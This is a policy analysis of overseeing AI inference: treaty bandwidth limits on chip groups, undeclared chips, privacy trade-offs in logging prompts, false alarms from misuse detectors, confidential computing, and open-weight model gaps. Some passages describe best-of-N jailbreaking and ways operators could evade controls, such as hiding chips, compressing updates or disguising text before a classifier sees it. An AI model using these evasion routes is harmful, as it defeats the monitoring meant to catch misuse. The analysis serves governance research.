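A treaty could also restrict the hardware so that large training runs become impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and a very slow connection to everything outside it.

Limiting the connection speed of each group of chips allows inference but hinders training across groups, because inference sends out far less data. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and about 17 bits per token, 128 chips produce 4.4 million bits a second, so a connection of 5 million bits a second would be enough. To train a 100-billion-parameter model together, the groups would have to exchange an update for every parameter, which at 16 bits each is 1.6 trillion bits. One exchange would take four seconds at 400 billion bits a second, a common connection speed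 in AI data centres, but 3.7 days at 5 million bits a second.

To verify bandwidth limits, inspectors would mostly need to check cables and network equipment, so they wouldn't have to see the model or any requests. The limits would be a small burden on operators of text services but a larger one for services such as video, which send out much more data. Governments could probably introduce these limits sooner than new chips, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that they become less effective as developers learn to train models across weakly connected chips. If developers could compress each update a hundredfold, exchanging one would take 53 minutes instead of 3.7 days.

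A single group can also train without any outside connection. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about seven and a half months. They would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The restriction would therefore stop a frontier pre-training run but not the fine-tuning of an existing model. It would also do little to stop reinforcement learning that uses most groups only to generate text.

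*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more precise control. A second processor attached to each AI chip would block any operation that took a training run past a set limit. It could also block powerful models from running without particular safeguards. Ansari places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms, and nobody has published how much this processor would slow the chip. Whoever set the rules would also gain easy and far-reaching control over what chip owners could do.

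### Chips that nobody declared

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips, truthfully reports every request they run, and hides another 2,000 chips in a different building. The verifier's 300 checks will all succeed, and so would a check of every request in the logs, because the logs contain none of the hidden chips' work. Proofs and attestations have the same gap, since they cover only the answers and chips that the operator presents. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of undeclared chips outside their design.

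Hidden work on declared chips is easier to find because the verifier knows how much those chips could have done. If the logs account for 60% of their capacity, the other 40% was either idle or used for unlogged work. Idle time is normal for a service with fewer customers at night, so the verifier would need power readings or internal network records to distinguish it from hidden work.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to trace sales and look for unexplained electricity use. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal a hidden data centre by its heat. These methods are more promising for large sites than small ones. At the power per chip that Epoch AI used for OpenAI, 2,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 2.2 megawatts, which wouldn't look unusual for an industrial building.

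## What would it cost in privacy?

How much privacy people would lose to oversight of inference depends mainly on whether anyone has to examine what they write to a model. A regulator can count a company's chips, or find out who rents them, without seeing any conversations. But to find a dangerous user, a company usually has to scan the text of everyone's requests, and most of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong.

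### What each kind of data reveals

The table starts with the least intrusive data.

| Data | What it can reveal | Proposals that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | How large a customer's AI operation is | Caps on chips; thresholds on total use |
| Account identity | Who owns and controls the customer | Customer screening; the US rule on remote access; trusted-user programmes |
| Timing and volume | When and how heavily someone uses a model | Limits for each customer; alerts for unusual spikes |
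| Content | What people asked and what the model answered | Misuse detection; re-running a sample of requests |

Whether identity records or timing data intrude more on privacy is debatable. Egan and Heim's scheme would put company owners' home addresses and dates of birth on file, which is worse for those few people than a chart of token counts. But a provider collects these details once, while timing data accumulate for as long as anyone uses the account. Timing data can also reveal something about content, as in the experiment where a classifier could usually identify an AI agent's task from encrypted traffic.

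Verification can intrude on customers' privacy even when an inspector only wants to know which model ran. The inspector may have to re-run customers' requests, so someone must keep the text of those requests.

Companies' contracts mostly protect content. OpenAI's *Your data* distinguishes content from "system data", which includes account details, billing records and usage statistics. A business can have OpenAI store its content in Europe, but OpenAI may still process the system data elsewhere. A regulator that asked only for computation totals, identities and usage patterns would therefore conflict less with existing contracts than one that also asked for content.

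### Why inference exposes more people than training

Oversight of AI training affects only a few companies. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. These customers have trade secrets to protect, but a provider can estimate the size of a training run without reading the training data.

The customers for inference include anyone who types a question into a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that conversations with AI may be among the most personally sensitive records people ever have. People use chatbots for legal worries, health concerns and emotional support, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Businesses send them financial records, unpublished research and confidential plans.

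A prompt may also be about someone other than the user. A doctor might ask a model to summarise the notes of a patient who has never used the service or agreed to its terms.

Ansari points out that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring each training run does not, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology. ChatGPT received a billion messages a day in early 2025, so even if reviewers had read only one in 10,000, they would have read 100,000 a day.

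### What the companies keep

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the text of business customers' requests for about a month by default. Some customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the company discards the text after processing the request.

| Service | How long the company keeps text | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
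| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Not kept | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic's API, by default | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if flagged as a violation |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention on Fable for eligible customers |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company can also keep its classifiers' scores for a flagged conversation for up to seven years. After a false alarm, Anthropic could therefore keep an innocent customer's text for two years instead of a month, and the scores for much longer.

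OpenAI has to approve a customer for zero retention, and it can withdraw the arrangement for particular models after giving written notice. In cases of severe risk, it may then keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A classifier can't detect this pattern if it discards each request after checking it.

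OpenAI agrees with this diagnosis. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later asks what security tools can detect in another. Either question on its own could come from an ordinary system administrator.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. When customers use Fable 5 through Amazon, Amazon stores the text and its staff may review what its classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The number of organisations with access to the text therefore depends on how the customer buys the model.

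Anthropic softened the rule within three months, after business customers objected (CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention while Anthropic introduces a system that stores the logs in customers' own cloud accounts. Individuals don't have that option. OpenAI's zero-retention terms exclude its free and paid personal ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. So a bank's routine correspondence can be better protected than a person's questions about a cancer diagnosis.

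### Logs in court

Once a company has stored conversations, other people can ask for them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

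Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure order endangered users' privacy, given that another court order restricted what the publishers could do with the logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

The sample was large but only a small part of the total, because OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Removing names offers limited protection, because a conversation about a rare illness or a small firm's finances can still identify someone.

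Earlier in the same litigation, in May 2025, Wang had ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until September. A court can therefore override a company's promise to delete logs after 30 days. A law that made model hosts keep conversations for safety inspectors would give litigants and police more records to request.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed five students and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned an account linked to the attacker because of violent content, but that a second account stayed active. The provincial government and victims' families are suing OpenAI for negligence.

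On 3 December 2026, a US judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations secret and ordered their release, apart from narrow redactions such as advice on making weapons. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's argument from US communications-privacy law failed. The public interest in these logs is much stronger than in 20 million strangers' conversations. The lawsuits also press companies to monitor more, because a company that misses a warning may have to defend itself in court.

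### Legal limits

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. It may collect only what its purpose requires and must delete the data once it no longer needs it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records and political opinions. A host can still scan requests for misuse, but it would struggle to justify keeping everyone's prompts indefinitely in case they became useful.

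In the EU, a law ordering hosts to keep records would also have to be proportionate. Heim and colleagues cite rules that make communications companies retain customer data as a precedent for giving compute providers a role in regulation, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive of this kind in 2014. It had required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, and when, for six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of messages, but the court found that the records could reveal a great deal about people's private lives and that keeping them for everyone was disproportionate.

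Later rulings allow general data retention for limited periods when a country faces a serious threat to national security. Courts might still strike down a permanent EU duty to log the timing of every customer's requests, even if no text were kept.

The Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. It is less clear how far that protection extends to chatbots, beyond ChatGPT's search function.

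In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies acting on their own. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that people generally cannot claim its protection for records they gave a bank. In 2018 it made an exception for detailed records of a phone's location, which police normally need a warrant to obtain. Chatbot logs arguably reveal more than bank or location records, but the courts have not settled which precedent applies to them.

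The Stored Communications Act, which OpenAI relied on in the Tumbler Ridge case, mainly limits when companies may disclose messages to others. It does much less to stop a company from scanning its own logs. Companies also rely on their terms of service. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI argued that a user suing it over privacy had agreed to terms under which it may share prompts with third parties. Even if that argument succeeds, it can't cover a patient described in a doctor's prompt, because the patient hasn't agreed to those terms.

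Compulsory scanning would be harder to defend than voluntary scanning. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but it does not require them to search for it. If a new law required AI companies to search every conversation for signs of a cyberattack, a court might treat them as agents of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the searches.

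### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a host has one million accounts, and ten belong to people misusing the model. The host's detector catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 10 | 9 |
| Other customers | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Only nine of about 1,009 alarms, or one in 112, are real. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the host would spend 500 hours reading honest customers' conversations and four and a half hours reading misusers'. The detector is accurate, but misusers are so rare that a tiny error rate among honest customers produces far more alarms than the misusers do.

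Running the detector repeatedly makes this worse. If the host ran it every day and its mistakes fell on random accounts each time, about 3% of honest accounts, or 30,000, would set off at least one alarm within a month. In practice, the same people, such as security researchers and toxicologists, would probably trigger it repeatedly. That would affect fewer people but concentrate the intrusion on those with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous subjects.

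A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request is much worse than 0.1% per account. At 0.1% per request, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A second automated check does the customer almost no harm. A ban can stop a small business from operating, and a report to the police can do lasting damage. A detector may be accurate enough for selecting which logs to examine but far too inaccurate to justify a ban.

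### Reading fewer conversations

One way to protect users' privacy is to give regulators only aggregate data. Software could sort requests by topic and report totals for groups of, say, at least 1,000 accounts. A regulator could then see how many hospitals depend on a model, or whether use by children is rising, without learning about any individual. Such totals are useful for monitoring harms that grow with the number of people using a model. They can't identify ten people misusing it, because the minimum group size that protects a patient with a rare disease also hides small groups of attackers.

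Another is Goemans and colleagues' suggestion that nobody open a customer's logs without two independent signals of misuse. Suppose the second signal, a sudden jump in use, appears for 90% of misusers and 1% of other customers. If the two signals' errors are unrelated, about eight misusers and ten honest customers will trigger both. Reviewers would then open about 18 accounts instead of 1,009, and nearly half of those would belong to misusers.

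However, the errors would probably be related, because security firms often trigger both signals. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged customers also showed a spike, reviewers would open about 208 accounts to find the same eight misusers. That is still a large improvement, but the rule works badly for misuse that requires little computation. If only one misuser in ten showed a spike, the host would find about one of the ten.

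A rule like this limits what people read, not what machines scan, since the classifier still has to process every customer's text.

### Leaving the logs with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to detect patterns across conversations without giving their own staff the text. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing and began introducing it in September 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* describes how it works for customers with zero retention:

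1. A classifier flags an exchange, or the system selects one as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the exchange and stores it in the customer's own cloud account for 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but not the records themselves.
4. If OpenAI's software finds a worrying pattern, OpenAI learns the type of risk and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert.

"Zero retention" here means that OpenAI retains nothing. The customer now holds a month of records it may not have kept before, and a court could order the customer to produce them.

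Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automatically checks a rolling window of requests for hacking, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, according to the company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The alerts go to the customer, whose own staff interpret them. This suits a bank, which may have legal duties about who can see its data and already employs people to investigate misuse by insiders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that dealing with the alerts becomes the customer's job, so a small company would have to find someone to do it.

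Both systems work best when the customer is honest and the misuser is an employee or someone with a stolen key. If the customer itself is the attacker, it can learn from a detailed alert what to avoid next time. OpenAI can still act on the category it receives, and Anthropic's ordinary safeguards continue to apply, but neither company's staff would routinely see the evidence. Because the companies have less access to what these customers write, it is more important that they know who the customers are and are selective about who gets these terms.

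### When privacy blinds the monitor

Encryption normally protects data in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the data to use it. Confidential computing keeps the data in a protected area of the hardware while the chip processes it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Attestation lets the customer check which software is running in that area.

A model host could put a misuse classifier inside the protected area and release only its verdict. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali argued that this could support strong safeguards without routine human access. He also listed unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

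False alarms make appeals especially difficult. If the host sees only that an account triggered a "cyberattack" warning, it cannot tell whether the account is one of the nine misusers or one of the 1,000 honest customers. OpenAI's answer is to let customers share the relevant conversations if they choose. But an honest customer with confidential medical data might be unable to share them, and a guilty one could share only harmless ones unless the system could prove that nothing was missing.

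The conflict is sharper when a customer rents chips and runs its own model. Confidential computing would hide the prompts, the answers and the model from the cloud company. The company would see only the bill, the power use and the volume of network traffic, which show how large a service is but not what it does.

Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will let customers prove facts about their work, such as whether they ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. But a customer with something to hide could use the same hardware to make inspection impossible, unless the provider required an approved classifier to run inside the protected area. Even then, a customer that controlled the rest of the software could disguise the text before it reached the classifier.

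### Who thinks the cost is acceptable?

Anthropic made the clearest case for accepting the loss of privacy. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company said it expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and hurt its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A company has little reason to invent a policy that drives away customers, so the rule is some evidence that the need is real. But Anthropic later moved to customer-held logs, which suggests that it had less need to hold the text itself than it first thought.

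Goemans and colleagues are more tentative. They support monitoring after release and a role for cloud companies, but concede that some of the legal and practical obstacles may be impossible to overcome.

Civil-liberties groups opposed a similar design in 2021, when Apple planned to have iPhones check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, objected that a system built to look for one kind of material could later look for others at a government's request. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

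The same objection applies to classifiers that report only a category of risk. They reveal little about each conversation, but whoever controls the list of categories decides what counts as suspicious. A government could begin with cyberattacks and biological weapons and later add leaks to journalists or plans for a protest, without changing the hardware or the storage. A published list that only the legislature could extend would offer some protection, as would a ban on using the alerts for anything beyond the listed risks.

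The objection is stronger against a legal duty than against one company's policy. A hospital that disliked Anthropic's 30-day rule could use an older Claude model or another company's service. If the law required every host to scan and store conversations, the hospital could avoid this only by running a model on its own chips.

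## Is inference too widely distributed to govern?

Some inference is too widely distributed to govern. Anyone with a good home computer can run an open-weight model in private, and no realistic rule would let regulators detect the few thousand tokens needed for one dangerous answer. But running a million AI agents requires thousands of advanced chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and that many chips are much harder to hide.

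### The case for giving up on control

Ord points out that inference, unlike a frontier training run, doesn't need thousands of closely connected chips, so an operator can spread it over many buildings or countries. An operator using an open-weight model also doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Someone who runs the model on their own chips has no model host to count tokens, no cloud company to check identities and no account to suspend. Ansari writes that this kind of use leaves regulators no shared system to monitor.

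Safeguards built into the model do little to help, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune it. Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning can disable safety training.

Ansari cites work suggesting that many small deployments could together use as much compute as one frontier service, without any being large enough to notice. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts that many more companies will produce frontier models if progress stops depending on enormous training runs. Strict rules for well-known hosts might then push the most worrying users towards compute that nobody monitors.

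### How far behind are open-weight models?

The case that inference is too widely distributed to govern is stronger if the models anyone can download are nearly as good as the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

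These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average over several months is more informative than the lag on a single date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, a difference similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Stewart notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

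The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A developer can keep a new ability from the public for roughly the length of these lags by restricting access to a closed model. If only approved security companies can use a new hacking skill, they may have about half a year to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The lead may be longer if developers had the ability in private models first, as Raschka says they may have.

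### What fits on one machine?

The leading open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary home computer. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. Compressed to about half a byte each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes, the combined memory of 51 top gaming cards. But the model would fit on three rented servers with eight H100s each, which would cost $48 an hour at an illustrative $2 an hour per chip. A cloud company would have no reason to scrutinize the order.

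Epoch AI calculated that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500 in 2025, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. The card has 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Keeping track of an 8,000-token conversation takes about 6.6 gibibytes and other software takes about 2, which leaves the rest for the parameters.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models of that size lagged the frontier by an average of 6.3 months on a broad index of AI performance and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI says the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

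Long reasoning also uses up memory. Epoch AI estimates that a 20,000-token output would need about 15 gibibytes of working memory, leaving room on the card for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Someone who relies on inference scaling at home may therefore have to start with a weaker model.

In a talk described by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM 5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. He called the forecast conservative, but it implies a longer wait than Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months, and GLM 5.2 was itself an open-weight model.

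Machines with more memory can run larger models. In tests for *OpenJarvis* (2026), workstations priced from $1,999 to $8,900 ran models with up to 122 billion parameters, three times the limit Epoch AI gives for the gaming card.

Older hardware also works if the user is patient. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) measured the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model on the main processors of two ordinary computers. The computer with a 2022 desktop processor generated 2.36 tokens a second, and the one with a 2018 mobile processor generated 0.62. These speeds are too slow for conversation but fast enough for a job that runs overnight.

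People can also pool their machines to run a model that none of them could run alone. In a decentralised network such as Petals, each computer holds part of the model and passes its results to the next. Every token has to go through the whole chain over the internet, which slows the model down. In 2023, Petals's developers reported up to 6 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

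Newer networks may be faster, but one good computer can already beat that speed. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates from memory speed that an Apple M4 Max could generate 10 to 11 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. For a single user, the main benefit of a network is access to larger models. Ansari adds that a decentralised network can at least be identified and monitored as a network, unlike a computer working alone.

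### Hosts in other countries

Someone without a suitable machine can pay a company abroad to run a model for them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying the model through Moonshot's API on the day it appeared there. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, a 50-million-token hacking attempt would cost between $100 and $500, or less with discounts for reused input.

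A regulator in Washington or Brussels would struggle to make Moonshot hand over its logs. Ansari notes that a national law binds a foreign provider only if it operates or sells in that country. One request can also involve a user in one country, a provider based in a second, a data centre in a third and chips designed in a fourth. Now that Moonshot has released the model's weights, a host with enough chips can run the model in any country.

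The spread of inference gives more governments some influence. Ansari cites research finding that countries with little computing power of their own can mostly regulate only how companies deploy AI, because nobody trains large models there. Such a country could set conditions for selling AI services to its residents, which would help protect consumers but wouldn't stop a resident from secretly using a foreign host.

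### From one computer to a data centre

Serving millions of people still takes a lot of hardware, even though a few tokens are easy to produce anywhere. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The estimate assumes that each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and that the rack handles hundreds of requests at once. The table compares the rack with two home computers and with a hypothetical data centre of 1,000 such racks.

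| Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | 500-token answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with a 2022 desktop processor | 27 billion | 2.36 | 204,000 | 400 |
| Apple M4 Max | 70 billion | 10.5 | 900,000 | 1,800 |
| One rack of 72 chips | 1 trillion | 400,000 | 35 billion | 69 million |
| 1,000 racks | 1 trillion | 400 million | 35 trillion | 69 billion |

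The comparison is rough. Only the first speed is a direct measurement, though Epoch AI adjusted its calculation for the rack to match real tests. The home computers' speeds are also for one conversation at a time, and they could generate more text in total if they ran several. Still, the rack generates as much text in a day as the M4 Max would in about a century.

The rack's estimated output is about 5,600 tokens a second per chip, eleven times the rough figure of 500 for an H100 used in earlier examples. The newer estimate assumes faster chips, a different model and software that handles many requests together. A regulator who used the older figure would underestimate what a modern rack can serve.

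### Which harms need a data centre?

At 10.5 tokens a second, the M4 Max could generate a 5,000-token answer about a dangerous pathogen in eight minutes, while the 2022 desktop processor would take 35 minutes. Overseeing large stocks of chips cannot prevent this, so protection depends on whether the downloaded model can answer correctly and whether the user can get the materials. The developer therefore has to test whether the model can give such answers before releasing the weights, because it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

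A hacking attempt takes longer but is still possible at home. The M4 Max would need 55 days if the model wrote all 50 million tokens. At 25 input tokens for each output token, a ratio Epoch AI uses for agents, the writing would take about two days, plus the time needed to read the input.

Some attacks also have a deadline. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so an attacker would have to act before users installed the update. A slow home computer might not produce an attack in time, but a few rented servers might, and neither the cost nor the number of chips would attract attention.

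Mass fraud is harder to run at home. A million conversations of 10,000 tokens each would take the M4 Max about 30 years, or three years if running several at once made it ten times faster. One rack could do the work in seven hours, so a limit on large data centres wouldn't stop a criminal group.

Even a very popular chatbot needs surprisingly few chips. If ChatGPT's billion daily messages in early 2025 had each received a 500-token answer, 15 of Epoch AI's racks could have generated all the answers, though with no spare capacity for busy periods or long reasoning. A host of that size would stand out as a customer but not in national statistics. At their rated speed, only five of these racks would pass the threshold in the US rule on remote access.

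The need for scarce chips is clearest with agents, which often work with long documents or large amounts of code. Suppose a million agents each write 35 tokens a second, or 35 million tokens a second in total. Epoch AI's figures imply that they would need about 84 racks, or 6,000 chips, if each request had 8,000 input tokens. With 128,000 input tokens per request, they would need about 3,400 racks, or 240,000 chips, which is 7% of all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

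A government would have a good chance of finding an operation with 240,000 chips, because a few companies own most of the world's supply and such a site needs a lot of electricity. It might miss one with 6,000. Both numbers will fall as chips and models become more efficient.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 study covers the inference that companies sell, where governments have the most to work with. It rates six ways to monitor inference, such as counting tokens, seven ways to verify it, such as attestation, and seven ways to control it, such as rate limits. Ansari judged from companies' documentation how close each one was to use:

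- Fifteen relied on technology that a major provider already had in commercial use.
- Two needed another two or three years of work. These were attestation for individual inference services and logs of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model a request used.
- Two needed perhaps five to ten years of research. These were cryptographic proofs and hardware certificates for each output.
- One, measuring the energy and cost of each request for oversight purposes, was speculative.

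He then judged whether each of the twenty mechanisms would work against developers, operators, users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of capability. This required 240 judgements. The table shows how many mechanisms he rated adequate against users and operators.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of someone else's service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
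| Operator that runs the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

He rated 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partial against a state that runs the model itself. Most of these mechanisms depend on a provider that keeps honest records and applies its own rules, and a state with its own chips can avoid the provider.

Ansari's results for people who fine-tune models are more mixed. Retraining can remove safeguards built into the model. A separate filter or an account ban can still work, but only while the person uses a platform that someone else controls.

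He also considered who could use the mechanisms. Cloud platforms and model marketplaces could use ten of them as main tools, national regulators seven, and countries acting together five. Companies acting through voluntary agreements had only one main tool, showing a model's reasoning. These results favour working through the companies that sell inference, even though some users will go elsewhere.

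Ansari's comparison with drug regulation is helpful for use that nobody can watch directly. Drug regulators collect reports of harmful effects after a medicine is approved and look for rare but serious patterns, without observing each patient who takes it. A regulator could similarly collect reports of AI-assisted attacks and frauds, including those involving self-hosted models. But it would learn about harm only after it happened, and victims often wouldn't know which model the attacker had used.

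### How much weight can the ratings bear?

The counts are more precise than the evidence behind them. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person independently rated how close seven randomly chosen mechanisms were to being used, agreeing with him on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Seven mechanisms are too few for either number to be reliable. The second person didn't check the 240 judgements about adversaries, so the finding that 17 mechanisms fail against a state rests on Ansari's reasoning alone.

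The evidence consists mainly of product documentation from May 2026. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon more briefly. He did not test whether a user could get around the controls. He limited the ratings to commercial providers and treated self-hosting, including on home computers, as a gap in coverage.

One rating is already somewhat out of date. Ansari wrote that researchers had demonstrated cryptographic proofs only for small models, but Anthropic's FlashProve has since worked with a much larger one.

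Ansari's partial credit for rate limits is hard to justify. He argues that even a state with its own chips must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, and that the platform can limit its use there. But in the same passage he lists quotas among the controls that self-hosting avoids. A state with enough chips could serve its own agencies or citizens without an outside platform and set its own limits. If it did need a foreign platform, that company could also check its identity or refuse it a licence, yet Ansari rates both measures inadequate.

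Without that credit, 18 mechanisms would be inadequate and two would be partial: attestation and cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools. Ansari gives these two credit because even a state would find the signatures hard to forge. But a state that hosts its own model doesn't have to forge a signature if it can leave it out. Signatures would constrain such a state only if other services refused to deal with unsigned agents, or if a treaty required the state to produce them.
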